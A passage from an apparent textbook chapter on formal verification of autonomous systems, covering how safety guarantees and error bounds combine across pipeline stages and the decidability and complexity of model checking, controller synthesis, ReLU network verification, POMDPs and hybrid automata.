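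A pipeline guarantees only the properties that every link between its stages preserves. Equivalence followed by refinement, for example, preserves safety but may lose liveness. If any link depends on a measured error rate, the result is a probability at some confidence level, however good the proofs are. It therefore helps if a pipeline records the status of each link. In Conner and colleagues' pipeline, a confirmed defect in the strategy stops the process. If the audit is incomplete, the pipeline can still generate a controller for inspection or testing, but it labels the final result as incompletely audited.

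### How guarantees combine

Two proofs form a chain only if the conclusion of one supplies the assumptions of the other. When the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s, it may accelerate if it has at least 11.4 metres free and makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. Suppose another team proves that the onboard computer delivers a decision every 0.2 seconds. Both proofs are correct, but the car can still crash. With 11.5 metres free, it accelerates for 0.2 seconds, covers 2.04 metres and reaches 10.4 m/s. It then needs 10.8 metres to stop but has less than 9.5.

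Such mismatches are easy to overlook because each team's own work is sound. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say the most significant barrier to certification is getting the formal model to agree with the assumptions of earlier engineering stages.

Error bounds are simpler to combine, because they add. Suppose that in a single run, the environment departs from the model with probability at most 0.001, the controller fails within the model with probability at most 0.01, and the hardware fails with probability at most 0.002. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ stand for these failures, then

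$$P(F_1 \cup F_2 \cup F_3) \leq 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.013$$

The sum counts a run with two failures twice, so it can be too high but never too low. The bound therefore holds without assuming that failures are independent. Assuming independence would lower it only slightly, to 0.01297.

With a backup, the failure probabilities multiply only if the failures are independent. Suppose a controller fails with probability 0.01 and its backup with probability 0.002, and an accident requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, an accident has probability 0.00002. If the same glare blinds both, the probability can be as high as 0.002, which is a hundred times higher.

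All the probability bounds in a sum must refer to the same unit, such as a run or an hour. A bound of 0.013 per run adds up to 1.3 over 100 runs, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

Uncertainty about test data adds in the same way. Suppose the measured intervals have a 0.05 chance of missing the true error rates, and a run is unsafe with probability at most 0.01 when the intervals contain those rates. Someone who collects the data and then runs the robot once faces a total risk of at most 0.06, and a better controller can reduce only the 0.01.

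The same arithmetic explains why a proof cannot justify more confidence than its assumptions deserve. Let *A* mean that all the assumptions hold, and suppose a proof shows that the system is safe whenever they do. Then

$$P(\textit{safe}) = P(A) + P(\neg A)\; P(\textit{safe} \mid \neg A)$$

The proof supplies the first term but no information about the second. If engineers are 95 percent confident in their model, the proof alone justifies 95 percent confidence in safety. Reducing the risk within the model from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the bound on the total risk only from about 0.051 to 0.050. Tests of the real machine can raise confidence further because they produce evidence even when the model is wrong.

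### What a richer model costs

A more detailed model can make the assumptions more realistic, but it also makes questions harder to answer. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input in finite time. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

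Two harder classes are PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME, the problems it can solve in exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| Question | What the model or language can express | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a finite model satisfy a CTL formula? | possible futures, such as "the robot can always get home" | yes | model size times formula length |
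| Does a finite model satisfy an LTL formula? | single runs, such as "the robot delivers again and again" | yes | exponential in formula length |
| Does a Markov chain satisfy a PCTL formula? | limits on probabilities | yes | polynomial in the number of states |
| Can a controller satisfy a GR(1) specification? | safety rules, recurring goals and assumptions | yes | exponential in the number of variables |
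| Can a controller satisfy any given LTL specification? | also "eventually for ever" | yes | doubly exponential |
| Can a ReLU network produce a forbidden output? | linear conditions on inputs and outputs | yes | NP-complete |
| Can a controller with partial observations and finite memory succeed with probability 1? | unreliable or missing sensor data | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it succeed with at least a given probability? | the same, with a numerical limit | no | – |
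| Can a timed automaton reach a bad state? | clocks that all run at the same speed | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it do so with one added stopwatch? | also a duration that can pause | no | – |

These results concern the worst case in a whole class. A tool can still settle many individual instances of an undecidable or NP-complete problem.

**Finite models.** For *N* states, *M* transitions and a formula of length |Φ|, *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) gives these costs, up to a constant factor:

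$$\text{CTL: } (N+M)\,|\Phi| \qquad\qquad \text{LTL: } (N+M)\,2^{|\Phi|}$$

A formula of length 10 contributes a factor of 10 to model-checking time in CTL and 1,024 in LTL. *Model checking* (2019) notes that each logic can express properties the other cannot, so the choice between them does not depend on time alone. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) states that the time for PCTL grows linearly with the formula and polynomially with the number of states.

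State explosion makes *N* the main difficulty, and more processors may not help much. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) proves that a single temporal operator is enough to make CTL checking one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists do not expect parallel computing to greatly speed up solving such problems.

Real running times can also grow faster than the formula for CTL suggests, as NuSMV's did in the warehouse. The formula describes an algorithm that goes through states and transitions one by one. NuSMV instead stores whole sets of states in a compressed form whose size is hard to predict.

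Developers may also want to check whether a list of requirements contradicts itself, meaning that no model could satisfy it. This check is PSPACE-complete for LTL and EXPTIME-complete for CTL. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide every case for PCTL, even if the models must be finite.

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows that synthesis from a GR(1) specification with *m* recurring assumptions and *n* recurring goals takes at most on the order of *mnN*² symbolic steps, where *N* is the number of states. Each step computes the predecessors of a whole set of states. Each additional Boolean variable can double *N* and so quadruple this bound.

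Full LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time is doubly exponential. For example, $2^{2^n}$ is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Developers used to have to switch from GR(1) to a much slower tool for full LTL if they had even one "eventually forever" requirement. In *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, Ehlers and Khalimov (2024) developed an algorithm that accepts any LTL requirement but stays efficient if only a few fall outside GR(1). It was roughly ten times as fast as a standard approach. It determines whether a controller exists but does not yet extract one.

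**Neural networks.** ReLU networks are hard to verify because they can evaluate logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

$$\textit{not}(x) = 1 - x, \qquad \textit{or}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

The second function is 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute *n* such conditions and add the results, so its output is *n* exactly when all the conditions are true. A verifier that determines whether the output can be *n* therefore determines whether the conditions can all be true together. That problem, known as 3SAT, is NP-complete.

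The 2017 Reluplex paper used an argument of this kind, but its encoding allowed solutions with inputs between 0 and 1 that match no assignment of true and false. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. However, the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

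**Partial observation.** In a partially observable Markov decision process, several states can produce the same observation, so the agent may not know which state it is in. This model suits a robot that relies on an unreliable neural network. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that an agent that sees the full state needs no memory to reach a goal with the highest possible probability, but an agent with partial observations may need memory even for a mediocre strategy. Whether such an agent can reach the goal with more than a given probability is undecidable.

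Allowing approximate answers does not help in general. Suppose we know that either some sequence of actions takes a robot to its goal with probability at least 0.99, or every sequence does so with probability at most 0.01. No algorithm can always determine which is true, even for a robot without sensors. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) cites this result and examines when success with probability 1 is possible, which is decidable if the controller has finite memory, as every real controller does.

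The answer also doesn't depend on the exact transition probabilities, so small errors in measuring them don't change it. But the memory required can be enormous. For ten states and a specification with two priority levels, Chatterjee and colleagues' upper bound is 2⁶⁰ memory states, or about a billion billion. Asking for less than certainty doesn't always make the problem easier. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proves that it is EXPTIME-complete to determine whether an agent has any chance of staying safe for ever.

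**Continuous motion.** A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) extends the PSPACE result for timed automata to variables that change at any rate within a fixed range. Its example is a tank whose water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. The result holds only if the model resets a variable whenever its range of rates changes and never compares variables with different ranges.

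Without either condition, the problem is undecidable. A single stopwatch is enough to make it undecidable, such as a variable that tracks a motor's total running time, stopping with the motor and later continuing from the same value. The proof uses programs with two whole-number counters, which can imitate any computer. A continuous variable can store a counter of any size, for example by representing the number *n* as 1/2ⁿ. An algorithm that could always predict whether the automaton reaches a given state could therefore predict whether any program eventually halts, which is impossible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still gives the same boundary between decidable and undecidable cases.

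*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a time limit makes the problem decidable for variables with fixed ranges if none of them can decrease, even without resets. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that this case is NEXPTIME-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. If variables can both rise and fall, the problem is undecidable even with a time limit, because a model can switch any number of times within a single second.

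The braking car is in none of these decidable classes because the rate at which its distance changes depends on its speed. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) explain in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* that, in theory, their prover's automation can fail only in the search for invariants. The remaining questions about real numbers are decidable, but the worst-case time is doubly exponential. In practice, this arithmetic is often the bottleneck when there are tens or hundreds of variables.

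### Four ways around the worst cases

Developers can restrict the specification language, as the supervisor pipeline does with GR(1). Bloem and colleagues argue that the restriction is mild, because many requirements divide naturally into assumptions and guarantees. They support this with specifications for two small industrial hardware designs, a buffer and a bus arbiter. When the language cannot express a requirement, developers may replace it with a similar one and lose something important, as when "stop immediately" became "eventually stop" for the robot in the nuclear store.

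A coarser model also reduces the computation needed. Temporal planning, in which actions take time, is undecidable with continuous time but decidable if time advances in fixed steps, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*. Even then, it can require an exponential amount of memory. DeepDECS also considers only controllers without memory, which avoids an undecidable problem but may miss a better controller.

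The price of a coarse model is precision, because the pipeline may reject a safe controller over behaviour that the real system cannot produce.

A monitor checks one run instead of all possible runs. For the braking car, this check takes only a few arithmetic operations per cycle. The developers give up knowing in advance whether the check will always pass, so they need a fallback for when it fails. They also give up verifying liveness properties, because a monitor observes only a finite part of the run.

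The remaining way is to let an untrusted person or program search for a certificate and to trust only the checker. KeYmaera X can check an invariant wherever it came from, and Rocq checks Claude's proofs. For a ReLU network, a list of active neurons can certify that a forbidden output is possible. Finding the right list may mean trying an exponential number of combinations, but checking it requires solving only one linear program. No known kind of certificate for showing that the output is impossible is always short enough to check quickly.

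This approach does not guarantee an answer. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or the certificate may be hard to find. For automata with a stopwatch, some safe systems have no certificate of a given kind. If every safe system had one, a program could search for certificates and unsafe runs at the same time. One search would always succeed, so the program would decide safety, which is undecidable for these automata.
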